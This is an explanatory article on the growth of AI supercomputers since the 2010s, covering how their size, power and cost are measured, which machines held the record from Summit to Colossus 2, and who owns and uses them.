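# Growth of AI supercomputers: computing performance, power and cost of the largest training systems since the 2010s

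## What is an AI supercomputer, and how is its size measured?

An AI supercomputer is a large group of AI chips on one site, which companies and public laboratories use to train AI models. AI chips are processors designed for the matrix arithmetic used in AI, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports 27,648 chips in the leading machine of January 2019 and 200,000 in the leading machine of March 2025. By May 2026, a single Meta site had nearly four times the computing capacity of that 2025 machine, according to Epoch AI, the research institute that published the paper's dataset.

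AI supercomputers are hard to compare across years and manufacturers. Even careful sources can give sizes for the same machine that differ by a factor of two, usually because they use the same name for different units.

### Why training takes many chips

A language model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Developers start from random values, run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this with new text many thousands of times. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition.

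A large training run would take centuries on a single chip. The H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Pilz and colleagues assume that chips average 40 percent of their maximum in real runs. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take one H100 about 800 years and ten thousand H100s about a month.

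Memory is the other reason large models need many chips. CoreWeave's *Specifications and availability for the H100 (InfiniBand) GPU instance*, a page from a company that rents out AI chips, lists servers with eight H100s of 80 gigabytes each, for a total of 640 gigabytes. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than the whole server holds, and training also has to store several other sets of numbers.

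So developers split the job. Some chips hold different parts of the model, while others hold copies of it and work through different text. After every step, they must pool their corrections before the next can start. Because thousands of chips wait for one another, the links between them matter almost as much as the chips. Inside a server, the H100s exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, at about 900 gigabytes per second, or 450 each way. Between servers, *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, part of an online textbook, gives about 50 gigabytes per second each way for a current InfiniBand network, roughly a ninth as much. Racks of these servers fill a building, with cooling units and backup generators around it or on its roof, and several such buildings on adjoining land make up a campus.

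### Where one machine ends

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on a contiguous campus that can support the training of large AI models. The system must contain AI chips and, on the day it starts operating, have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. To decide whether a chip outside their hardware dataset counts as an AI chip, they look for number formats used in training, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, fast memory and a record of having trained a notable model.

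The threshold in the second test changes with the size of the leading system. It was below the equivalent of 1,000 H100s until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, so a machine that qualified one year might not have qualified the next. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets the rules for the later version of the dataset, keeps the changing threshold for the study period but fixes it at the equivalent of 1,000 H100s for systems after 2024.

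The campus boundary was chosen from four options. A single building would have been simpler, but operators connect chips across neighboring buildings closely enough for them to work as one machine. A fixed radius of two or five miles is impractical because outsiders do not know the exact location of most systems. The most accurate option would be to ignore distance and count any linked set of chips that can train a large model together, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models over several campuses. But this requires knowing how the sites connect, which companies almost never disclose.

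Defining an AI supercomputer by its campus is a compromise that leaves some doubtful cases. Pilz and colleagues marked 20 entries as possibly spanning more than one campus and 8 as probably doing so. They also include systems whose internal network may be too slow for efficient training, because an owner can replace the network for roughly 10 to 20 percent of the machine's cost. Epoch AI later renamed the dataset "GPU clusters" because some of its systems lack the network for demanding AI work or serve other purposes, though in ordinary use "GPU cluster" and "AI supercomputer" mean much the same. It has now deprecated the dataset in favor of a database of data centers.

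### The machine, the site, the stock and the run

An AI data center consists of buildings, cooling, power equipment and the chips inside. It can house one AI supercomputer that a single developer uses for training, or serve several customers at once. The chips' owner and user are often different companies. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI as their user, while OpenAI and Microsoft both use the capacity at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Because several users can share a campus, its total capacity is an upper limit on the size of the supercomputer that any one of them has there.

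A company's whole stock of chips is usually much larger than its largest machine. Meta publicly claimed to have 350,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024, but Pilz and colleagues could place only 149,000 in identifiable single systems. Part of that gap comes from missing data, and part comes from large companies spreading their chips over many sites and using a good share of them to answer users' requests (inference) instead of for training. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's data center database held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity when the database started.

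A training run is a job that a supercomputer performs for a limited time. OpenAI's training run for GPT-3 in 2020 took about two weeks, and Epoch AI calculates that xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, could complete it in under two hours. Owners seldom devote a whole machine to one run for as long as they could. Pilz and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required.

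### Operations per second

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The prefixes tera, peta and exa mean 10¹², 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Summit, the leading machine in 2019, is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and is rated at 200 petaFLOP/s. According to the laboratory's *Summit by the Numbers* (2018), if everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need 305 days to match one second of Summit.

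NVIDIA, which supplied Summit's chips, lists the machine's speed in *Introducing the World's Most Powerful Supercomputer* as 200 petaFLOP/s in double precision and 3.3 exaOPS in tensor operations, more than sixteen times as much. The two figures differ because of precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Using fewer bits makes numbers less exact, but they take less memory and circuitry. Since 2017, AI chips have also had units called tensor cores that quickly multiply small matrices of these shorter numbers. Geist's slide presentation on Summit lists the speed of one of its V100 chips as 7.5 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits, 15 at 32 bits and 120 at 16 bits.

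AI training tolerates the rounding errors of lower-precision arithmetic, but many physical simulations do not. Until the 2010s developers mostly trained with 32-bit numbers. They moved to 16 bits in the late 2010s and are now moving to 8. The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500, is therefore a poor guide to AI performance, because its main test measures 64-bit arithmetic, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Benchmarking Mixed Precision Performance* (2021) explains. Microsoft's Eagle scores 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on that test and Japan's Fugaku scores 4.4 × 10¹⁷, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8 bits because Fugaku has no GPUs.

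Most figures for AI supercomputers are peak performance, which is the speed on the chip's data sheet multiplied by the number of chips. Calculating it doesn't require running the machine, so a figure exists for almost every system, but it always overstates the speed on actual work. For example, Summit's first result on a mixed-precision benchmark, in 2019, was 450 petaFLOP/s, about a seventh of its 16-bit peak.

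Peak performance can also rank chips wrongly. AMD's MI300X has higher peak performance than NVIDIA's H100, but the analysis firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training because of its software. Peak performance is an even weaker measure for inference, where speed depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. NVIDIA's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing speed but comes close to it on some inference tasks. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

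### The H100-equivalent and its two versions

The number of chips is a poor measure of a supercomputer's size because one chip can be many times as fast as another. Analysts therefore measure size in H100-equivalents, dividing the machine's peak performance by that of one H100. But the H100 has two relevant peaks, about 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits, and sources differ over which one they use.

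For a machine made of H100s the choice makes no difference, because the numerator and denominator both double. Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and close relatives, comes to about 200,000 either way. The choice matters a lot for older machines. Pilz and colleagues put Summit at 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 16 bits, or about 125 teraFLOP/s per chip. (Their footnote gives 10¹⁹, but that contradicts their statement that Colossus is more than 50 times as fast.) Using the per-chip figure and dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives Summit 3,492 H100-equivalents. The documentation of Epoch AI's GPU cluster dataset instead divides a machine's best speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the H100's 8-bit speed. Summit is fastest at 16 bits, so this rule gives it about 1,750.

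The choice of count also changes the growth rate. From Summit to Colossus, performance rose about 57-fold by the 16-bit count and about 114-fold by the count that includes 8-bit performance. The larger figure treats the move to 8-bit training as a gain in size, which is fair only if developers really train in 8 bits. Epoch AI describes its measure as giving a rough "sense" of size and warns that it suits machines from before about 2021 less well. It can also understate later machines. Frontier, which Oak Ridge opened in 2022, comes to 7,283 H100 equivalents in the dataset but would come to about 14,570 on a pure 16-bit count.

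NVIDIA's data sheets also normally double a chip's speed by quoting it "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. Most frontier training runs don't use sparsity, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves the H100's advertised 8-bit speed of 3,958 teraFLOP/s to 1,979. Comparing an advertised 8-bit speed with a 16-bit speed without sparsity therefore produces a fourfold error.

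Chip counts can be ambiguous. NVIDIA's GB200 contains two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 GB200s, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI has found that when a company announces "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", it usually means 50,000 GPUs.

### Watts and dollars

Thermal design power (TDP) is the maximum power that a chip can draw continuously, 400 watts for NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100. IT power is the electrical capacity for all servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and the losses in converting the current. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), and its ideal value is 1.0. (Pilz and colleagues turn the fraction upside down in their main text and have it right in their appendix.)

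Epoch AI estimates that Abilene, with two buildings running in March 2026, had 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of facility power. The ratio of these capacities, 1.4, is the peak PUE. Operators publish a PUE based on energy used over a year or so, which tends to be a little lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues count facility power, while the headline figure in Epoch AI's data center database is IT power, so comparing the two directly will understate the growth.

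Cost is also measured in two ways. Hardware cost covers chips, servers and network equipment, while capital cost adds land, buildings, cooling and power equipment. At Abilene on the same date, hardware cost was an estimated \$5.4 billion and capital cost an estimated \$7.8 billion.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

Sources state growth either as a doubling time or as a yearly factor. A quantity that doubles every T months doubles 12/T times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12/log₂(g) months.

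| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years | A quantity with this doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | about 380× | Computing capacity of the largest single AI data center, since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| 9 months | 2.5× | about 100× | 16-bit performance of the leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| 13 months | 1.9× | about 25× | Hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |

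A two-month difference in doubling time amounts to almost a factor of four after five years. Rounding also produces small inconsistencies. For instance, Pilz and colleagues report that power grew by a factor of 2.0 a year, under a heading that gives a doubling time of 13 months. Their more exact figure of 1.95 corresponds to about 12.5 months.

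## Which machines have been the largest since the 2010s, and who owned them?

Government laboratories owned the largest AI supercomputers until about 2022, and American companies have owned them since. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, the successor of Elon Musk's xAI. In its late November 2026 ranking, Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s.

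The table gives sizes in H100-equivalents by the 8-bit count, which divides by the H100's 8-bit speed. Sizes up to March 2024 combine data-sheet speeds with chip counts from owners, scientists who used the machines or, for GPT-4, an unconfirmed report. Sizes from August 2024 are Epoch AI's latest revised estimates. An ≈ marks a chip count inferred from the estimated capacity because the owner has not disclosed one.

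| Date | Machine | Chip owner | User at the time | Chips | H100-equivalents (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Titan, Tennessee | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Scientists | 18,688 NVIDIA K20X | about 40 |
| 2013 | Tianhe-2, Guangzhou | Chinese state | Scientists | 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi | about 50 |
| 2018 | Summit, Tennessee | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Scientists | 27,648 NVIDIA V100 | about 1,750 |
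| 2021 | Sunway OceanLight, China | Chinese state | Scientists | about 107,500 SW26010-Pro | about 3,000 |
| 2022 | Frontier, Tennessee | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Scientists | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 7,283 |
| 2022 | GPT-4 cluster | Microsoft | OpenAI | about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 (unconfirmed) | about 7,900 |
| March 2024 | Meta's Llama 3 cluster | Meta | Meta | 24,576 NVIDIA H100 | 24,576 |
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | Google | TPUs, number unknown | 80,000 |
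| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI | xAI | 100,000 H100 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI | xAI | 150,000 H100, 50,000 H200 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | nearly 500,000 Trainium2 | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | ≈145,000 GB200 GPUs | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | ≈750,000 Trainium2 | 471,000 |
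| March 2026 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | ≈1.1 million Trainium2 | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 110,000 GB200 and 330,000 GB300 GPUs | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | ≈580,000 GB200 and GB300 GPUs | 1,475,000 |

### The 2010s: research on a few chips, records in government hands

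In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. Training took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games. That same year, Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened Titan, a supercomputer with more than 9,000 times as many GPUs, which researchers used to simulate climate, combustion and materials.

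AI researchers had little use for a machine like Titan. AlexNet's parameters, about 60 million, fit on two GPUs with three gigabytes of memory each, and methods for spreading one training run over thousands of GPUs came years later. Google later built machines specifically for neural networks. It announced a "pod" of 256 second-generation TPUs in 2017, with 11.5 petaFLOP/s, and a pod of 1,024 third-generation TPUs a year later, with more than 100 petaFLOP/s. Summit, which opened in 2018, had roughly thirty times the 16-bit performance of that later pod, although Google could install many pods.

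Titan and Tianhe-2 are in the table because they had the most accelerators, chips that do heavy arithmetic for a computer's main processors. Tianhe-2 had 48,000 accelerators and Summit had 27,648, but Pilz and colleagues do not rank Tianhe-2 among the ten fastest AI supercomputers of January 2019. Each Xeon Phi chip in Tianhe-2 could perform about 2 teraFLOP/s at 32-bit precision, while each V100 in Summit could perform about 125 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

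The tenfold error in Pilz and colleagues' footnote would put Summit at about 17,700 H100-equivalents. That would make it larger than Frontier, its successor at Oak Ridge, and Summit would have kept the record until the H100 machines arrived.

Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the trend of later years. They could not tell whether these were the largest until 2021 or whether their dataset lacks larger ones. Most of the early systems were used for scientific research instead of large training runs, so Summit held the record with capacity that AI developers mostly did not use.

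### From Summit to the first H100 machines

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a machine whose performance was well below the record. Microsoft announced in May 2020 that it had built a computer with 10,000 GPUs exclusively for OpenAI, and GPT-3's developers reported training on V100s, the chip used in Summit. If all 10,000 were V100s, the machine had 36 percent of Summit's performance, or about 630 H100-equivalents.

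Governments also owned the next two record-holders. OceanLight, a Chinese machine from 2021, used about 107,500 Chinese-designed processors. China never entered it in the Top500 ranking, so outsiders know its size from papers by scientists who used it for simulations and, in one case, to train a very large neural network. Frontier followed in 2022. It used AMD chips and was the first machine to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the Top500's 64-bit test.

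A company may already have caught up with Frontier in 2022, depending on an unconfirmed chip count and the precision used to compare the machines. OpenAI has never published the size of the machine that trained GPT-4. The usual figure, about 25,000 A100s, comes from a 2023 report by SemiAnalysis. At 8-bit precision, that is about 7,900 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Frontier's 7,283. At 16-bit precision, Frontier was almost twice as large, because its AMD chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, while the A100 is twice as fast at 8 bits.

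With the arrival of H100 clusters, it became clear which machines were largest. In March 2024, Meta described two new clusters of 24,576 H100s each and said it was training Llama 3 on one of them. Each had more than three times the 8-bit performance of Frontier or the GPT-4 cluster.

But Meta's clusters may never have held the record. Epoch AI later estimated that Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, already had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Google keeps its TPUs for its own data centers and publishes little about where they are. Pilz and colleagues describe their coverage of TPUs as limited, and they could identify only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. So the entries before August 2024 are the largest publicly known machines, and there may well have been bigger ones.

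### Colossus 1 and the sites that overtook it

xAI built its first large machine inside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, put the construction time at 122 days. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, about 25,000 H100-equivalents were running on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September. The site doubled to 200,000 chips the following February, and 30,000 newer B200s brought it to 276,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025.

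A site's computing capacity can also fall temporarily. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 fell to 209,000 H100-equivalents that September, when its operators removed some chillers while building cooling towers, and recovered in November.

Colossus 1's lead in early 2025 was smaller than the data available at the time suggested. Epoch AI later estimated that Project Osmium, a Microsoft site that serves OpenAI, had about 150,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025.

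Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, took the record in mid-2025 with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, each slightly more than 0.6 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the opening of the first seven buildings to 23 June because their roofs had been complete for over five months by then. The first confirmation came in October, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were already running in Indiana. New Carlisle may therefore have passed Colossus 1 some months later than the table shows.

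In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational cluster in SemiAnalysis, with an exception for Google. This is compatible with Epoch AI's ranking because SemiAnalysis was ranking single, tightly connected clusters, while Epoch AI ranks whole sites.

Company announcements can also cover more than one site. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Anthropic's models were running on a million Trainium2 chips in Amazon's Project Rainier. Those chips were spread across three states, with only about half at New Carlisle, so Rainier as a whole doesn't count as one machine under the campus definition.

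Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta then became the largest, with 370,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* confirms that it began operating in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the start of its first two buildings to 14 October. Microsoft has disclosed the chip type, GB200, but the count in the table is inferred from a ratio of about 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU. New Carlisle regained the lead in December when four more buildings opened, and extended it with another five in March 2026.

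These changes at the top are less certain than their precise dates suggest. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its capacity estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and its opening dates to be within three months. In October 2025, Fairwater's estimated capacity was 1.23 times New Carlisle's, a gap within that margin of error.

### A record that did not survive revision

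In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, as the largest site in late February, with 490,000 H100-equivalents, and again in late May, with 760,000. The statement that a Meta site had nearly four times the capacity of the Colossus of March 2025 was based on the second figure and no longer holds.

Meta put many of Prometheus's chips in weatherproof tents, alongside ordinary and rented buildings, and a tent can look finished well before its servers are switched on. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, as revised in October 2026, treats one group of six tents as still idle in May. An infrared drone video from 31 August showed warm roof vents on four of them, and about two thirds of the adjoining gas plant's capacity was running. The revised estimates for Prometheus are 419,000 H100-equivalents from January until that summer and 536,000 at the end of August. New Carlisle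 was larger throughout, but in May Prometheus was about twice the size of the 2025 Colossus.

The February record was doubtful even on the old figures, because Prometheus's lead over New Carlisle was only 4 percent, far less than the error in either estimate.

### Colossus 2 and the ranking in late 2026

The evidence for Colossus 2 is better because SpaceX disclosed chip counts in its filing to go public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches these counts with satellite images of the cooling equipment. A first group of 110,000 GB200 GPUs started running in October 2025, and 110,000 GB300 GPUs followed by April 2026. At least 220,000 more GB300 GPUs were running by mid-June.

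Colossus 2 reached 1.112 million H100-equivalents about two weeks earlier than Epoch AI had forecast, giving it 62 percent more than New Carlisle. Epoch AI had expected New Carlisle to regain the record in late June with 820,000, but its next buildings were delayed until October.

The top five in Epoch AI's late-November ranking are all in the United States:

| Site | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | Basis of the latest increase |
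|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | Expansion after August 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | Estimated opening of the last two buildings on 1 November |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | Estimated opening of two buildings on 19 October |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | Expected start of more gas power and tents by 30 November |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | Expansion since the opening in October 2025 |

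Colossus 2 would be the largest even at its June size. The order below it is much less certain. Oracle, which equips the Abilene site in Texas for OpenAI, said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the site's eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts those six as 764,000 H100-equivalents and infers the opening of the other two from the pace of earlier construction. Without those two, Abilene would be level with Fairwater Atlanta. Prometheus would be well behind both if its remaining gas turbines were late.

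By number of chips New Carlisle would be first, since it has over a million Trainium2s and Colossus 2 has fewer than 600,000 GPUs.

### The companies that use other companies' machines

Anthropic is now among the largest users of these machines, though it doesn't own the chips at any of the five. It uses New Carlisle, which Amazon built up for it. In May 2026 it also agreed with SpaceX to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, which Anthropic put at more than 220,000 GPUs. New Carlisle and Colossus 1 together have about 1.09 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Abilene. Anthropic also shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, but the size of its share is not public.

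Epoch AI's record series lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in 2024, before the agreement, because it attaches a site's current user to all of its past entries. In that early period, xAI trained its own Grok models there.

Anthropic depends on chips designed by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. It uses Google TPUs at Lake Mariner in New York State, a site that grew to an estimated 293,000 H100-equivalents at the end of October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

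OpenAI has relied on other companies' machines since at least GPT-3. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings for Oracle's chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Oracle will own the hardware at most of Stargate's American sites, and that SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, will own it at the other two, in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas. QTS developed Fairwater Atlanta, which OpenAI probably shares with Microsoft.

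Google and Meta mostly own the chips they use, so the owner of Papillion or Prometheus is also the AI developer using it. But a list of owners for the other record sites since 2025 would omit Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Ownership and country shares

The shift to company ownership extends well beyond the largest machines. Pilz and colleagues estimate that companies' share of the total performance in their dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20 percent. Companies built faster leading machines, as well as many more machines to serve a growing number of users.

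The true corporate share is probably even higher, because the data omit far more company chips than public ones. Public laboratories tend to publish their machines' specifications and submit them to rankings, but Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only about 15 percent of the chips held by the largest companies.

The United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in the dataset in March 2025, and China had about 15 percent. Britain, Germany and Japan, which had all been important in traditional supercomputing, had become marginal. The American and Chinese shares imply a ratio of five to one, but the first version of the paper is inconsistent about that ratio, so the shares are safer to quote.

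It is hard to check how accurately these shares describe global capacity. The dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of it, and outsiders cannot verify the Chinese entries individually because Epoch AI withholds their names and rounds their values to protect its sources. A machine's location is also a weak guide to who uses it, because many of the machines are available through cloud services and a company in one country can rent a machine in another.

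Epoch AI's newer site database covers more of the total, an estimated 44 percent in September 2026, but it does not give reliable country shares because the researchers prioritized American sites. It does show large sites outside both countries. In its June 2026 series, the largest site operating outside the United States was DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, at about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

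### Large sites in China

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is the best-documented large Chinese site that uses Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. The site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Its present capacity is almost exactly what Google had at Papillion two years earlier.

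A November 2026 report by Ben Cottier, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, puts Horinger at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, in Memphis. That ratio is consistent with Colossus 2's capacity in the summer. Using its late-November capacity, the ratio is between 5 and 6 percent.

Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's June series puts Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at about 130,000 H100-equivalents since January 2026. Estimates for Chinese sites also change a lot, because a building's cooling equipment is better evidence of its power than of the chips inside. On 6 November Epoch AI cut its figure for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents but left the power estimate nearly unchanged. The new estimate replaces most of the 910C chips assumed earlier with a mixture that includes about 84,000 of NVIDIA's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese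 market.

Global Times (2026) reported in March that Shenzhen had started the country's first cluster of about 10,000 chips that relied entirely on Chinese technology, with a performance of 11,000 petaFLOP/s. The article does not state the precision, but if it is 16 bits, the cluster equals about 11,000 H100s in 16-bit performance. The claim to be first seems to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate that the first building at Horinger alone held more than 20,000 Ascend chips in June 2025, unless "entirely" refers to the software and network as well.

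The largest claim concerns Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which develops the GLM models. In July, Bloomberg cited one unnamed person in reporting that the company had finished a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* notes that the report did not identify the chips.

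If the full gigawatt went to servers with the same mix of chips as Horinger, the site would have about 480,000 H100-equivalents, a third of Colossus 2's total and far more than any Chinese site in Epoch AI's June series. That would take about 660,000 chips, but the only chip numbers in the report are for several clusters of more than 10,000 each.

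## How are power and cost estimated from a chip count?

Owners often announce how many chips a machine has, but rarely how much power it needs or what it cost. Pilz and colleagues therefore calculated most of these figures by multiplying the chip count by a few standard factors. For Colossus 1 in March 2025, they estimated about 300 megawatts and \$7 billion. The power estimate is more reliable because chip makers publish how much power most chips can draw, while large buyers keep what they pay private.

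### Finding the machines

The researchers started with automated Google searches. They divided the period from January 2019 to March 2025 into 12-day windows and searched each one for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster". They took at most 30 results per search, so short windows gave lesser-known machines a better chance of appearing. They also searched for each country in each year.

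This produced more than 20,000 web pages. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract the name and chip count of every machine mentioned on them. After removing repeats, they had about 2,500 candidates. They collected more sources with Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked the candidates by hand. Two analysts searched separately for Chinese machines, using a method the team keeps private.

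The Top500 ranking supplied many of the public machines, but it lists processor cores instead of chips, so the researchers divided the number of accelerator cores by the number in one chip. For example, Epoch AI's dataset records 3,106,752 accelerator cores for JUPITER, a German machine that opened in 2025. At 132 cores per GPU, that makes 23,536 GPUs. JUPITER pairs each GPU with one ordinary 72-core processor, and dividing its other 1,694,592 cores by 72 also gives 23,536.

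Pilz and colleagues used 470 of the 825 entries in the full list. They left out 99 that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be on a single campus, 15 that were too doubtful and 113 that were still planned. Duplicates arise easily because one cluster can look like two machines in a search. For example, Meta announced a cluster of 24,576 H100s for Llama 3, and its later paper on Llama 3.1 mentioned 16,384.

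The growth rates are based on far fewer machines, the 57 that opened between January 2019 and March 2025 and were among the world's ten fastest at the time. Some of these entries are uncertain too. One is a cluster of 65,536 H200s that Oracle offered to cloud customers in November 2024, but the researchers noted that Oracle may only have been advertising what it could build. Another is a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and their estimate of 100,000 H100s there is based almost entirely on rumor and inference. If a chip count is 20 percent too high, the power and cost calculated from it are also 20 percent too high.

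### From chips to megawatts

Pilz and colleagues calculate the maximum power of the whole facility as follows:

Power = TDP × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers the other computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage. The researchers derived it from the specifications of the DGX H100, NVIDIA's server with eight H100s. Each H100 has a thermal design power of 700 watts, so the eight chips can draw 5.6 kilowatts, and multiplying by 2.03 gives about 11.4 kilowatts.

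Multiplying by the PUE then adds cooling and conversion losses. A 2024 report on American data centers by Shehabi and colleagues put the average PUE in 2023 at 1.14 for specialized AI facilities and 1.43 for all data centers. Pilz and colleagues assumed the same 0.29 gap in every other year, which gave AI facilities a PUE of 1.22 for 2019 and 1.10 for 2025.

Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100s and H200s, all with a TDP of 700 watts:

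- The chips alone can draw 200,000 × 700 W = 140 MW.
- With the other computing equipment, this becomes 140 × 2.03 = 284 MW.
- With cooling and conversion losses, it becomes 284 × 1.10 = 313 MW.

The power estimate depends heavily on the two multipliers. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) uses a multiplier of 1.82 instead of 2.03, citing the same NVIDIA server, which lowers the estimate for Colossus 1 to 280 megawatts.

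The PUE may be too low for this purpose, because it reflects average conditions instead of the hottest days. For newer data centers, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.4, the average of estimates from the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, and SemiAnalysis. At that PUE, Colossus 1 would need 357 megawatts with the factor of 1.82, or 398 with 2.03. Estimates for the same 200,000 chips therefore range from 280 to about 400 megawatts.

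A single overhead factor also ignores differences between chips. For servers with NVIDIA's GB200, Epoch AI multiplies the GPUs' power by 1.53 for the rest of the server and by 1.14 for equipment outside it. The combined factor is 1.74, less than the 2.03 that Pilz and colleagues applied to every chip. But applying the higher peak PUE of 1.4 brings the total multiplier to 2.44, compared with 2.23 in the original calculation for Colossus 1.

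All these figures are maximums. The Uptime Institute estimates that AI servers are only about 70 percent utilized on average, even in training, and that they rarely draw their full rated power. Operators can also cap each chip below its TDP to fit more chips into a fixed power supply.

### From chips to dollars

The cost formula works in a similar way:

Hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

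Pilz and colleagues adapted it from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which is also the source of the first two multipliers.

Multiplying a chip's price by 1.64 gives its share of the price of a complete server. This factor is the average ratio of the price of an NVIDIA eight-GPU server to the price of eight separate GPUs, which was 1.66 for the A100, 1.69 for the older V100 and 1.54 for the still older P100. An A100 cost \$15,000 in 2020, so eight cost \$120,000, while a server containing eight cost about \$199,000. The difference pays for processors, memory, the links between the chips and NVIDIA's markup.

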